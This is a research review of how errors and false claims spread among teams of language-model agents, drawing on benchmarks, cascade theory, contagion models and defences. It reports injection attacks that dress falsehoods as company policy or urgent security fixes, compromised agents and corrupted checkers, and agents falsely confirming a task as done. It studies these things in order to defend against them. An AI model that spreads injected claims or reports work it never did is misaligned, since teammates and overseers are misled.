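Wang and colleagues tested CoBel-World with pairs of agents on two sets of simulated household tasks, using three language models. It used 64 to 79 per cent fewer tokens for communication than the comparison system that used the fewest, and was 4 to 28 per cent more efficient at the tasks. With GPT-4o, pairs using CoBel-World delivered 85 per cent of the objects in a transport test, compared with 81 per cent for CoELA, an older system that writes messages at fixed points.

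In the other test, pairs of GPT-4o agents needed an average of 52 steps to finish a task. Writing beliefs in ordinary language instead of the formal one raised this to 55, and removing the belief updates and predictions raised it to 68. Most of the benefit seems to come from reasoning about the teammate rather than from the formal language. These figures measure efficiency, not how often the agents' beliefs were true.

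Wang and colleagues also published examples of failures. In one, Alice told Bob that she would continue exploring the office and carry objects to the bed. Bob's model recorded that Alice believed the bed was in the office, which she had not said. The formal language preserved this mistaken attribution in a precise form. In another example, Bob told Alice that he planned to put a loaf of bread into an orange.

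A third example is less clear. Bob predicted that Alice would search the kitchen, because food is usually there. Wang and colleagues call this a belief error because nothing in the test made food more likely to be in the kitchen. But they also write that objects in the test were placed where one might plausibly find them, which would make Bob's guess reasonable.

Sending fewer messages can also hide errors. If Bob wrongly believes that Alice already knows the apple has moved, he has no reason to tell her. Wang and colleagues mainly compare CoBel-World with systems that communicate more, so their results don't show whether the agents would have done better without sending any messages.

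### Does talking make agents agree about the world?

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür tested this directly using PARTNR, a benchmark of household tasks for a simulated robot and a simulated humanoid. The two start in different rooms, and each keeps a private record of the rooms, furniture and objects it has seen. Only the humanoid can clean, fill or switch on objects, so some tasks need both agents.

Some pairs of agents sent no messages. In other pairs, sending a message either took up a turn or could be done in the same turn as an action. The instructions either told agents to send messages only when necessary or encouraged them to send more. The table gives the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A conflict occurs when both agents are choosing their next action at the same time and choose the same action on the same object.

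| Communication | Tasks completed | Conflicts | Messages per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.6% | 94.1% | 0 |
| Costs a turn | 52.9% | 1.5% | 3.8 |
| Costs a turn, encouraged | 47.1% | 0% | 4.2 |
| Free | 41.2% | 22.4% | 13.4 |
| Free, encouraged | 39.2% | 1.4% | 19.2 |

Talking nearly eliminated conflicts, but the agents completed fewer tasks. Letting them send messages without using a turn didn't help, so the turns used for talking can't be the main reason. When messages did use a turn, the success rate also fell with two other models, by 37 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 5 for Mistral Large. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones might do better. The sample size is also uncertain, because Dongre and Hakkani-Tür report 100 tasks in one place and 80 in another, and most of the success rates above don't correspond to a whole number of tasks out of either total.

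To measure agreement, they compared the sets of objects, furniture and rooms that each agent knew about:

overlap = number of things both agents know about / number of things at least one knows about

Suppose two agents each know about eight objects, six of which they have in common. Together they know about ten, so the overlap is 6/10. If one agent then mentions two real objects that only it has seen, the overlap rises to 8/10. If it instead mentions two objects that neither has seen, the other agent adds them to its beliefs and the overlap falls to 6/12.

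When sending a message used up a turn, the overlap in what the agents had seen was 0.67. After adding what they had told each other, it fell to 0.51. About two-thirds of the things they mentioned were things neither had seen. Without these, talking would have raised the overlap to about 0.86 instead of lowering it. Silent agents reached 0.92 because both had explored much of the same house.

The measure has limits. Agents expected to find some of the unseen objects because the task called for them, so not every mention of an unseen object was an invention. The measure also adds an invented object only to the receiver's beliefs, even if the sender believes in it too. It counts which objects agents know about but doesn't account for where they think those objects are, so two agents could score highly while disagreeing about every object's location.

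In one run, the robot and the humanoid had to put a toy pineapple next to some toy food and then move both to a shelf. The robot placed the pineapple and told the humanoid which counter it was on. The pair achieved all of the task's goals, whereas a silent pair had achieved a third of them.

Another run shows how a false belief can override correct observations. The agents had to move a kettle, a lamp and a backpack to the entryway, then put everything on a chair in the dining room. At the first step, the robot falsely announced that it had moved the kettle. The humanoid correctly reported that it couldn't find a kettle, but then confirmed the robot's claim. When the robot said it was still looking for the kettle, the humanoid wrongly corrected it, and the robot accepted the correction.

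The agents failed to find the lamp and backpack and agreed to skip them. The humanoid later reported that it had fetched the kettle from the entryway and was placing it on the chair, although no kettle had ever been there. The pair achieved none of the task's goals, while a silent pair achieved 83 per cent. Silent agents often duplicated each other's work, but they could not convince each other that an unfinished job was done.

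## Why can repetition among agents pass for evidence?

When the humanoid confirmed that the robot had moved the kettle, two agents were asserting something that neither had seen. An agent that hears the same claim from two teammates often can't tell whether each of them checked it or one copied it from the other. If it treats a copied claim as separate evidence, it is double counting. The effect is easiest to measure in sensor networks, because each estimate comes with a numerical uncertainty.

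### One measurement reported twice

Suppose robot A measures the distance to a pallet as 10 metres. Its measurements have a variance of 4, so they are typically off by two metres. A sends its estimate to B and C, which can't see the pallet, and both forward it to D. D now has two estimates of 10 metres, each with a variance of 4.

D treats the two estimates as independent, so it adds their precisions (one divided by variance). The sum is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, so D reports a variance of 2. This would be correct if B and C had each measured the distance, but D has only A's measurement, whose variance is still 4. With k copies, D would report a variance of 4/k. With 16 copies, it would report a typical error of half a metre, though the real one would still be two metres.

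This overconfidence does the most harm when new evidence arrives. Suppose D drives closer and measures 14 metres, also with a variance of 4. The two measurements should get equal weight, for an estimate of 12 metres. But if D has counted A's measurement 16 times, it gives its own measurement only 1/17 of the weight and estimates 10.2 metres.

An agent can also double count its own evidence. Suppose A and B have each measured the distance once, with a variance of 4. B averages the two measurements, correctly reports a variance of 2, and sends the result back to A. If A combines B's average with its own measurement as though the two were independent, it reports a variance of 1.33. But the combined estimate gives A's measurement twice the weight of B's, so its true variance is 2.22, slightly higher than that of the average B sent. Jain and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Interacting Large Language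 Model Agents*, call this "data incest" and describe how it can arise when agents broadcast their updated beliefs without coordinating.

Even without copying, robots' estimates can be correlated because the robots start from the same map or are subject to the same random disturbances, according to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026). Graf (2026), in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics*, warns that the assumption of independent errors routinely fails in groups of robots. Engineers can check for correlated errors by comparing actual errors with reported variances. The average squared error should be about equal to the reported variance, but it is twice as large when two copies of A's measurement are counted as independent, and 16 times as large with 16 copies.

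### Combining estimates when the correlation is unknown

If D knew that both messages came from A, it could discard one. In a large network, D may have no way to find out. Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published a method for this situation, covariance intersection, in 1997. For two estimates x₁ and x₂ of a single quantity, with variances P₁ and P₂, it gives

1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂

x = P × (ω × x₁/P₁ + (1 − ω) × x₂/P₂)

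where x is the combined estimate, P is its reported variance and ω (omega) is a weight between 0 and 1. Ordinary fusion gives both precisions full weight, whereas here the weights add up to one.

For the two copies of A's estimate, P₁ and P₂ are both 4, so 1/P is 1/4 for any value of ω. D therefore correctly reports a variance of 4. More copies would give the same result, because combining an estimate with itself this way doesn't change it.

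The reported variance also isn't too small when the estimates aren't copies. A weighted average of two errors that each have a variance of 4 can't have a variance above 4, however the errors are correlated. *State Estimation* (2026) notes that this guarantee holds for any ω from 0 to 1. The guarantee requires that the original variances aren't too small, so covariance intersection can't correct an estimate that was overconfident before D received it.

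This method loses precision. If B and C had made independent measurements, the variance of their average would be 2, but D would still report 4. For a single quantity with unequal variances, the best choice of ω gives all the weight to the more precise estimate.

Covariance intersection is more useful when a position has several coordinates. Suppose one robot knows a pallet's east–west position with a variance of 1 and its north–south position with a variance of 16, and another robot has these variances reversed. With ω = 0.5, covariance intersection gives a variance of about 1.9 in both directions. Treating the two estimates as independent would give about 0.9. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026) uses covariance intersection to combine position estimates from several drones, choosing the ω that minimizes overall uncertainty.

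Robots can avoid some of this loss by recording what their estimates have in common. *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion* (Ajgl and Straka, 2024) describes methods for completely unknown correlation as mature, and those for partly known correlation as still an active area of research. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* recommends that robots exchange what each new measurement adds to their predictions, rather than complete estimates that include everything they received earlier.

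### Can language models discount repeated reports?

Written claims don't usually come with a variance, so developers often tell language models to count each source once. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested whether this instruction helps.

Each test case had a hidden yes-or-no answer and two sources that each gave three reports. Any single report was right 65 per cent of the time. Shao and colleagues varied the correlation between the errors of reports from the same source, from 0 (independent) to 1 (fully dependent). Values in between are like several agents separately interviewing the same customer, where a second interview can correct a misheard word but not the customer's own mistake.

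The prompt stated the reliability, the correlation and which reports shared a source, so Shao and colleagues could calculate the exact probability a model should give in each of 2,976 cases. For three agreeing reports from one source, the table shows how many independent reports they are worth and roughly how many Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, counted them as.

| Correlation between reports | Correct value | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
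|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.9 |

Haiku treated three fully dependent reports almost like three independent ones. Anthropic's larger Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.01 of the correct values at correlations of 0.3 and 0.6. GPT-6 Luna, also from OpenAI, gave agreeing reports too little weight at both levels, the opposite of Haiku's mistake.

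The instruction was to use only the earliest report from each source. When the reports were fully dependent, it made Haiku more accurate. When they were independent, it made Haiku, Opus and Sol less accurate, because they followed it and discarded four useful reports out of six. Opus and Sol had been almost exactly right without the instruction, but with it their answers were typically about 21 percentage points from the correct probability. Like covariance intersection, the instruction protects against copies but loses information when the reports aren't copies.

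A more general note about avoiding both over- and under-counting did not cause this damage, but it improved the average result very little. Grouping the reports by source had a similarly small effect.

These results show that some models can do the calculation when they know how the reports are related, but agents reading a shared store usually don't know this. Shao and colleagues cite a study of medical evidence by Krishna and colleagues, which found that models could recognise that reports described the same clinical trial and still give them too much credit.

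Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found that models strongly discount exact repetitions. But agents that consult the same document or use the same tool may describe what they found in different words, which can make their messages look more independent than they are. Kawada and Kellis also found that a model is more likely to adopt another source's error if it already considered that wrong answer plausible. Agents built on the same language model are particularly at risk, since they are likely to find the same wrong answers plausible.

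### When following others is rational

Even agents that never double count can end up agreeing on something false. In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Banerjee (1992) gives the example of 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Before anyone gets a tip, A has a 51 per cent chance of being better. Each person then gets a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A chooses first and goes to A.

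The second person can infer the first person's tip from that choice. That tip cancels out her own, which favours B, so she goes by the original odds and also chooses A. She would have chosen A whatever her tip, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position she was in. Everyone ends up at A, although the 100 tips together make it practically certain that B is better.

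Everyone in this example reasons correctly, but the second person's choice hides her tip. If she had followed it, the third person would have seen one person choose each restaurant and, also having a tip for B, would have gone to B. Banerjee calls the harm her choice does to everyone after her a "herd externality".

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) describe the same process in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. In an informational cascade, an agent's best choice is to follow earlier agents regardless of its own evidence.

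### How often a cascade is wrong

Suppose agents decide one after another whether to accept a new rule. The rule is true, but the agents know only that it has a 50 per cent chance of being true. Each agent runs its own private test, which gives the right answer 70 per cent of the time, and then writes "accept" or "reject" in a shared store without giving the test result. If its evidence is evenly balanced, an agent flips a coin.

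Agent 1 follows its own test. If agent 2's test points the same way, agent 2 makes the same choice. If it points the other way, the two tests cancel out and agent 2 flips a coin. After two agents, there are three possible outcomes:

- Both accept, with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 × ½ = 0.595.
- Both reject, with probability 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 × ½ = 0.195.
- They make different choices, with probability 0.7 × 0.3 × ½ + 0.3 × 0.7 × ½ = 0.21.

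If agents 1 and 2 both accept, agent 3 accepts too, even if its own test result is "reject". That result cancels agent 1's, but agent 2's acceptance still counts as evidence because agent 2 was more likely to accept if its result was "accept". Agent 3 therefore calculates a 57 per cent chance that the rule is true. Since agent 3 would accept whatever its result, agent 4 learns nothing from its choice and faces the same decision. The same is true for every agent after that, so the cascade continues regardless of later test results.

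If both reject, a cascade begins in the wrong direction. If they differ, their choices cancel out and agent 3 is in the same position as agent 1. The chance that the group eventually enters a wrong cascade is therefore

0.195 / (0.595 + 0.195) = 24.7 per cent

This matches the general formula that Bikhchandani and colleagues derive. Cascades also start quickly. The chance that one has begun is 79 per cent after two agents and 99.96 per cent after ten.

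The agents would do much better if they tested the rule separately and then voted. The table shows the chance that the last agent to decide is right when each agent sees all the earlier choices, and the chance that a majority of independent tests is right.

| Number of agents | Last agent in sequence is right | Majority of separate tests is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 74.2% | 78.4% |
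| 9 | 75.3% | 90.1% |
| 21 | 75.3% | 97.4% |
| 101 | 75.3% | Over 99.99% |

In the sequence, almost all the benefit comes from the first few agents. A vote keeps getting more accurate as agents are added because every test counts, but only if the tests' errors are independent. Kohli's panel of nine language models, whose errors were correlated, was hardly more accurate than its best member.

A cascade can also mislead an observer into double counting evidence. Someone who understands how the agents choose should be 75 per cent confident in the rule once the first two have accepted it, and no more confident when another hundred do. An observer who mistakes ten acceptances for ten independent positive tests would be 99.98 per cent confident.

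One remedy is to stop the first few agents from seeing each other's choices. Banerjee shows that a group might agree to this before its members know their places in the order. In the example, if the first nine agents decided separately, those after them would be right about 90 per cent of the time. Agents 3 to 9 would each lose a few percentage points of accuracy.

A cascade is also easy to disturb, because it depends on so little evidence. If somebody publishes one more test with 70 per cent accuracy and it contradicts the group, the justified confidence in the group's choice falls from 75 to 57 per cent. The next agent whose own test also contradicts the group will then go against it, so private tests matter again. Bikhchandani and colleagues use this fragility to explain why fashions can change suddenly.

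### Do language-model agents form cascades?

Jain and Krishnamurthy apply this theory to agents that each read a private text and announce a decision. They prove that, under their assumptions, the agents eventually all make the same decision regardless of what they read. If each agent also shares its observations with a fixed number of the agents that come next, this may delay the cascade but does not prevent it, because agents still know only the decisions of those further back.

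In an experiment by Jain and Krishnamurthy, agents used Mixtral, an open language model, to judge whether a user was spreading hate speech. Each reading was right 80 per cent of the time. They show two runs with different starting beliefs. Both ended in a cascade, and in one the agents settled on the wrong answer.

But the language model only turned the text into a simple observation, which a separate program combined with the group's belief using Bayesian updating. The experiment therefore shows what happens to well-calibrated agents that use a language model as a sensor, not how a language model behaves when it reads other agents' decisions itself.

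Some of the theory's assumptions fit language-model agents well. Agents often work in sequence, limited context can keep them from reading everything their predecessors saw, and privacy rules may stop them from passing on the original text. A store that keeps only short conclusions also leaves later agents without that text.

The assumption of exact Bayesian updating is harder to defend. In *Steering the Herd* (2025), language-model agents underreacted to private evidence that agreed with their beliefs and overreacted to evidence that contradicted them. They therefore needed a stronger group belief before ignoring their own evidence, which should make some cascades less likely than the theory predicts.

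Agents also tend to differ from what the theory assumes in two ways that could make cascades worse. Their private readings aren't independent if the same language model makes the same mistake in each. And unlike the people in Banerjee's example, they may not know who decided first or who had read whose conclusion, so they can't tell which choices add information.

How agents learn of others' opinions also affects how much they follow the majority. In an experiment by Cho and colleagues, a model read a tally of how many agents had chosen each answer. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) criticises this design because models may recognise it as a conformity experiment. When agents instead had to infer one another's opinions from a discussion, the tendency to follow the majority shrank, and in some set-ups disappeared. Results from one format may therefore not apply to the other. A store that labels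 a claim "confirmed by eight agents" is closer to the tally.

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) points out that following others leads to a cascade only if there is also a feedback loop, in which each choice strengthens the signal that later agents see. Even then, the group may recover. A later analysis of Music Lab, an experiment where people could see how popular songs were, found that popularity came to match the songs' appeal more closely as choices accumulated. Models of contagion address how errors spread and die out in networks of agents.

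### Agreement, independent agreement and truth

Suppose three agents have each written in a shared store that a rule is true. The rule had a 50 per cent chance of being true beforehand, and any evidence an agent has of its own is right 70 per cent of the time. The three entries can justify very different levels of confidence, depending on how many of the agents have their own evidence.

| How the agreement arose | Chance that the rule is true |
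|---|---|
| One agent ran a test and the other two copied its conclusion | 70% |
| The agents decided in sequence, seeing earlier choices | 75% |
| Each agent ran its own test before seeing the others' results | 93% |

Agreement alone shows only that the agents assert the same thing. Independent agreement is much stronger evidence, but three independent tests can still all be wrong by chance, and the 93 per cent figure holds only if the agents share no source of error, such as a faulty tracking page.

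An agent needs to know what the others relied on to judge how much weight their agreement deserves. Suppose five customer-service agents disagree about whether the courier accepts address changes after 5 pm. Agents 1, 2 and 3 say it does, and agents 4 and 5 say it doesn't. If they share only their conclusions, "yes" wins a vote by three to two.

Now suppose the agents also share their evidence and its source. Agents 1, 2 and 3 all relied on the same email from a customer, while agents 4 and 5 each tried to change an address and failed. The group therefore has one piece of evidence for "yes" and two for "no". If each piece is independent and right 70 per cent of the time, and both answers were equally likely to begin with, there is a 70 per cent chance that the answer is "no". Sharing this information reverses the group's conclusion, although no agent has made a new observation.

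Shared evidence also makes it easier to leave a cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare a group that sees only earlier choices with one that sees the private signals behind them. In the second group, an agent that follows the majority still adds its contrary evidence to the common pool, so a long enough run of contrary signals changes the group's choice.

Evidence takes longer to read than a conclusion, and it may contain private information. A short record of what each agent observed, when it observed it, and which earlier entries it used would often show that three claims depend on one email. But Kawada and Kellis found that a claimed source changes how much weight a model gives to a report, even if nothing in the text verifies the claim. A false source label could therefore make a copied claim look like independent evidence.

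## When does one agent's error spread, and when is it corrected?

An agent may adopt, ignore or contradict a false claim it reads, and it may later drop one it has adopted. Findings from 2026 seem to conflict on whether errors more often spread or get corrected. In some studies, one false sentence reaches every agent within a few messages, while in others errors shrink as agents read each other's work.

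### A contagion model for false claims

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, describe the spread of a single false claim with the kind of mathematics used for infectious diseases. Their model has three ingredients:

- β (beta) is the chance that an agent adopts the claim after reading one teammate who holds it.
- δ (delta) is the chance that an agent holding the claim drops it in a given round, whether by forgetting it, correcting itself or checking an outside source.
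- A is a table of who reads whom, with a 1 where one agent reads another and a 0 elsewhere.

If sᵢ is the probability that agent i holds the claim now, its probability in the next round is

(1 − δ) × sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ) × fᵢ

The first part covers agents that already held the claim and kept it. The second covers new adoption, where fᵢ is the chance that at least one teammate passes the claim on:

fᵢ = 1 − Π (1 − β × sⱼ)

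The symbol Π means multiplying the results for every teammate j that agent i reads. If β is 0.1, an agent that reads one teammate holding the claim has a 10 per cent chance of adopting it. With two teammates the chance is 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent, and with four it is 34 per cent. Each exposure counts as a separate attempt, even if all four teammates copied the claim from the same place. The model therefore suits agents that mistake repetition for evidence better than it suits agents that count each source once.

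### What the threshold predicts for five agents

While few agents hold the claim, an agent's risk is roughly β times the sum of its teammates' probabilities. In a network where messages circulate, the expected number of agents holding the claim is then soon multiplied in each round by

1 − δ + β × ρ(A)

An error therefore grows at first if β × ρ(A) is greater than δ. The spectral radius ρ(A) measures how strongly the connections multiply something that keeps circulating through them.

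In a full mesh of five agents, each agent reads the other four. If every agent has a 1 per cent chance of holding the claim, the chances of the four agents that each one reads add up to 4 per cent. This is four times its own chance, so ρ(A) is 4. In a two-way star, a hub reads four outer agents, and each outer agent reads only the hub. If the hub's chance is 2 per cent and each outer agent's is 1 per cent, the chances of the agents they read add up to 4 per cent for the hub and 2 per cent for each outer agent. Each total is twice the agent's own chance, so ρ(A) is 2.

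With β = 0.1 and δ = 0.3, the growth factor is 1.1 for the mesh and 0.9 for the star, so the mesh amplifies the error and the star doesn't. The table shows the full model's predictions if one agent starts with the false claim.

| Round | Full mesh | Star, error starts at the hub | Star, error starts at an outer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 agents | 1.0 agents | 1.0 agents |
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
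| 5 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

In the mesh, the average number of agents holding the claim levels off at about 1.1, because agents drop it almost as fast as others adopt it. An error above the threshold therefore survives but need not take over the group. In the star, an error that starts at the hub can spread briefly even below the threshold.

### Why the threshold fails for a chain

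In a one-way chain, agent 1 writes to agent 2, agent 2 writes to agent 3, and so on. If β is 0.92 and no agent drops the claim, an error has a 0.92⁴, or 72 per cent, chance of getting through all four links of a five-agent chain on the first pass. Yet the criterion predicts that an error in a chain will never grow, however large β is, because no message returns to an earlier agent and ρ(A) is therefore 0.

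The criterion describes what happens over many rounds. If agents sometimes drop the claim, a chain eventually loses it, provided the first agent stops repeating it. But a chain of agents often runs only once, and the last agent's output is the final product. β and the number of links then matter more than ρ(A).

One of the networks Xie and colleagues tested was a one-way chain of this kind. Their best fit was β = 0.92 and δ = 0.005, and 92 per cent of agents had the claim by the fifth round. They do not discuss how this result fits with their criterion, although they call the criterion a heuristic and not a calibrated predictor of risk.

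The recovery rate of 0.3 in the worked example is also much higher than their fitted values of δ, which ranged from 0 to 0.10 without a defence. For the mesh, β was 0.37 and δ was 0.025, so β × ρ(A) was 59 times as large as δ. With values like these, almost any network in which messages circulate is far above the threshold, so the criterion can't be used to distinguish a safer design from a riskier one.

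The low recovery rates may be partly due to the test's design. The "claim" in these runs was a random codeword, which an agent had no reason to reject as false, and an agent counted as having adopted it if its output contained the codeword. The model matched the average spread to within about 3 to 7 percentage points, but it had two adjustable numbers and only four data points for each network. On records of real attacks, where the text had meaning, the model's typical error was about 17 points.

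### One outdated notice in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues also tested a meaningful error in six popular frameworks for building teams of language-model agents. They gave one agent in each team of three or four a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, then counted how many agents repeated the notice or relied on it.

In five of the six frameworks, every agent adopted the error. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89 per cent of agents did. The error moved one agent at a time along chains and reached nearly every agent within three messages in meshes. Some teams included a reviewer agent, but this did not reliably stop the spread.

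The starting point mattered a great deal in the two star-shaped frameworks.

| Framework | Error starts at the hub | Error starts at an outer agent |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% |
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% |

The contagion model predicts that a hub is more dangerous than an outer agent, but it underestimates the difference. In a star of four agents, its early-growth formula predicts that a hub's error is 1.7 times as influential as an outer agent's, but the measured ratios were 10.3 and 6.3. One likely reason is that a hub does more than relay messages. In LangGraph, it also decides which agent works next and updates the record the team works from, so it can leave out an outer agent's mistake.

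The error had an unusual advantage in all these results. The researchers put the notice into the seeded agent's system-level instructions, the standing text with which a developer configures an agent. Models are trained to give such text priority, and it stays in the agent's context at every step. The experiment therefore shows how a team passes on something that one member has been told to treat as settled, but it is much weaker evidence of how a team handles a momentary mistake.

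In a separate test using ordinary messages, the researchers injected one false message into each run and checked whether the falsehood appeared in the team's final product. Plainly stated falsehoods appeared there at rates near zero in almost every combination of framework and task. The main exception was MetaGPT on mathematics problems, at 47 per cent. When the same kind of falsehood came with a phrase such as "per company policy", it appeared in at least 85 per cent of runs in five of the frameworks. When it was presented as an urgent security fix, it appeared in at least 77 per cent.

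CrewAI was more resistant. The disguised messages succeeded 32 to 52 per cent of the time, compared with 98 to 100 per cent in LangGraph, which has the same star topology. How a framework routes and reuses messages can therefore matter as much as its topology. This simple test also shows that the wording of a claim can decide whether it spreads. Other deliberate attacks use shared memory or text designed to copy itself.

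### Checking claims before they are delivered

To stop errors from spreading, Xie and colleagues placed a program between the agents. It splits every outgoing message into single claims and keeps a graph of where each claim came from and which others it depends on. It then sorts the claims into three groups:

1. If confirmed claims already imply the new one, the program delivers it.
2. If the new claim contradicts a confirmed one, the program blocks the message and sends it back to its writer with the conflicting evidence.
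3. If neither is the case, the claim is uncertain. Depending on the setting, the program either delivers it with a warning label or first checks it against a knowledge base with the help of a language model.

The lightest setting only labels uncertain claims, the balanced setting checks those from influential agents, and the strict setting checks them all. The table compares these settings with self-review, where each agent rereads its own message before sending it. Tokens and time are averages for runs that produced a usable, uninfected result.

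| Defence | Final product free of the falsehood | Tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 12,749 | 92 s |
| Lightest setting | 89% | 21,227 | 150 s |
| Balanced setting | 93% | 30,844 | 180 s |
| Strict setting | 94% | 57,610 | 218 s |

In a separate comparison, runs without any defence used about 7,400 tokens and took 41 seconds, so even the lightest setting roughly tripled resource use. The averages include the plainly stated falsehoods, which often failed anyway. For the two disguised kinds alone, the lightest setting kept 86 per cent of final products clean, while self-review kept only 6 per cent clean. The lightest setting did worst on LangGraph with messages that appealed to company policy, where it kept 58 per cent clean.

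Two other defences kept the falsehood out of more than three-quarters of final products, but mostly by disrupting the work. Only 11 per cent of runs with one defence and 16 per cent with the other produced a usable product without the falsehood, compared with 88 per cent under the lightest setting of the claim-tracking program.

Blocking false claims was essential. When the researchers let the strict version detect them but not hold them back, only 3 per cent of final products were clean, about the same as with no defence. The program also has to find evidence against a claim, and the researchers built the knowledge base for these tasks. An agent exploring a new environment may have no such reference.

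In the runs that Xie and colleagues analysed with their contagion model, the defence cut β sharply, for example from 0.42 to 0.07 in LangGraph. β × ρ(A) was still above δ, but the share of agents that ended up with the claim fell from 80 to 18 per cent. The defence worked by slowing the error so much that it didn't reach most agents before the task ended.

### Majorities outvote misinformed agents

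A team may also give the right answer while some of its members remain wrong. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) studied how a false passage affects agents that have no intention to deceive. Teams of three copies of the same language model debated questions about common sense, moral judgement and general knowledge for up to five turns. The researchers gave the false passage to none, one, two or all three of the agents, and repeated the experiment with three open models.

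A majority can protect a group without any discussion. Suppose an agent is right 85 per cent of the time normally and 30 per cent of the time after reading a false passage. If three agents answer independently and then vote, the group is right this often:

| Misinformed agents | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 94% |
| 1 of 3 | 80% |
| 2 of 3 | 45% |
| 3 of 3 | 22% |

In a group of three, one misinformed agent does limited damage because the other two usually outvote it. To find out what debate adds, Becker and colleagues compared each debate with a vote in which the same number of agents had read the false passage but none saw the others' answers. Most earlier comparisons lacked this baseline.

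When one agent was misinformed, debate was never significantly better than the silent vote. On moral questions it was worse for all three models, by 7 to 12 percentage points when the debate ended in a vote. The misinformed agent sometimes persuaded a teammate who would otherwise have voted correctly.

With two or three misinformed agents, the result reversed. Debate beat the silent vote by up to 24 points when the agents voted at the end, and by up to 29 points when the last speaker gave the group's answer. Two of the models did better with debate than with the silent vote on all three kinds of question, but Llama 3.3 did worse with it on common-sense questions. Even after debate, a group whose three agents had all read the false passage was 16 to 45 points less accurate than a single agent that hadn't read it.

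Uninformed majorities prevail over misinformed agents "by outvoting, not by convincing", as Becker and colleagues put it. In debates among five agents, only 10 to 36 per cent of the misinformed agents that began with a wrong answer ended with the right one. The final answer may be right, but an agent that keeps its false belief can take it into the next task.

Misinformed agents disagreed with their teammates far more often than other agents did, which gave them more chances to win someone over. In a given disagreement, though, an agent that hadn't read the passage was no more likely to switch if its teammate was misinformed. Speaking order also had a large effect. Others adopted the misinformed agent's answer in 24 to 62 per cent of cases when it spoke last, and in at most 17 per cent when it spoke first.

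The debates used only passages that two other language models had judged likely to mislead. On the common-sense and moral questions, these passages lowered a single agent's accuracy three to seven times as much as the rest did, so ordinary misinformation should do less harm.

A one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points of accuracy when all three agents were misinformed and voted, and up to 28 when the last speaker decided. The warning did not significantly reduce accuracy when the agents voted after reading true information. Adding an agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote, after the others had stated their solutions, never raised accuracy. Like the blocking test by Xie and colleagues, these results suggest that a check works best before a claim has influenced any agent.

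### Do errors shrink as agents revise each other's work?

Agents also make mistakes that nobody planted. A hallucination is a fluent statement from a language model that is false or unsupported. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) tracked hallucinations through chains of two or three agents writing about topics such as vaccines, black holes and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original question and everything earlier agents had written.

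In 250 three-agent chains, the average hallucination score fell from 0.42 for the first agent to 0.27 for the last, on a scale from 0 to 1. Errors seemed to be diminishing along the chain rather than spreading, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 78.9 to 76.9 per cent. To find out why, Jamshidi and colleagues matched individual claims between one agent's text and the next.

| What happened to a claim | Share |
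|---|---|
| The next agent corrected it | 35.2% |
| It stayed false | 21.3% |
| It became less wrong | 19.4% |
| It disappeared | 11.4% |
| It became more wrong | 7.3% |
| The next agent damaged or removed a true claim | 3.8% |
| It changed in some other way | 1.6% |

Corrections were common, but agents also lowered the score by leaving things out. A text with fewer specific claims has fewer chances to be wrong, but it gives the reader less information.

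The main result is hard to interpret because the models always ran in the same order. According to the published averages, GPT-5.3, which had the highest hallucination score, always came first in these runs, and Llama 3, which had the lowest, always came third. The decline could therefore reflect the change of model as well as the effect of revision. In a further test that varied the order, chains that ended with GPT-5.3 had final scores of 0.33 and 0.34, compared with 0.42 when GPT-5.3 went first. Reading earlier drafts therefore seems to have lowered GPT-5.3's score, but by little more than half the decline in the headline figures.

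In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026), six agents answered 1,317 factual questions over five rounds of discussion. The amplification factor is the hallucination rate in the last round divided by the rate in the first, so a value below one means that the hallucination rate fell.

| Condition | Amplification factor |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.94 |
| Two agents coordinate false claims | 1.12 |
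| One agent adds false claims in the first round | 1.28 |
| The program that checks claims is corrupted | 1.45 |

Errors shrank without an attack and grew under every kind of attack. However, the average hallucination rate without an attack was under 2 per cent, so multiplying it by 0.94 lowers it by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Surprisingly, one compromised agent amplified errors more than two did, which is a reason to treat the ranking of attacks with caution.

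Under attack, errors spread least in a ring, where each agent exchanges messages only with its neighbours. The table compares the ring with a full mesh and a scale-free network, in which a few agents have most of the connections. Each pair of figures gives the result first without and then with a defence that checks claims, gives less weight to unreliable agents and cuts off the worst ones.

| Topology | Amplification factor | Average number of agents in a cascade |
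|---|---|---|
| Ring | 1.18 → 0.94 | 2.1 → 1.2 |
| Full mesh | 1.37 → 1.01 | 4.8 → 2.5 |
| Scale-free | 1.45 → 1.12 | 5.6 → 3.2 |

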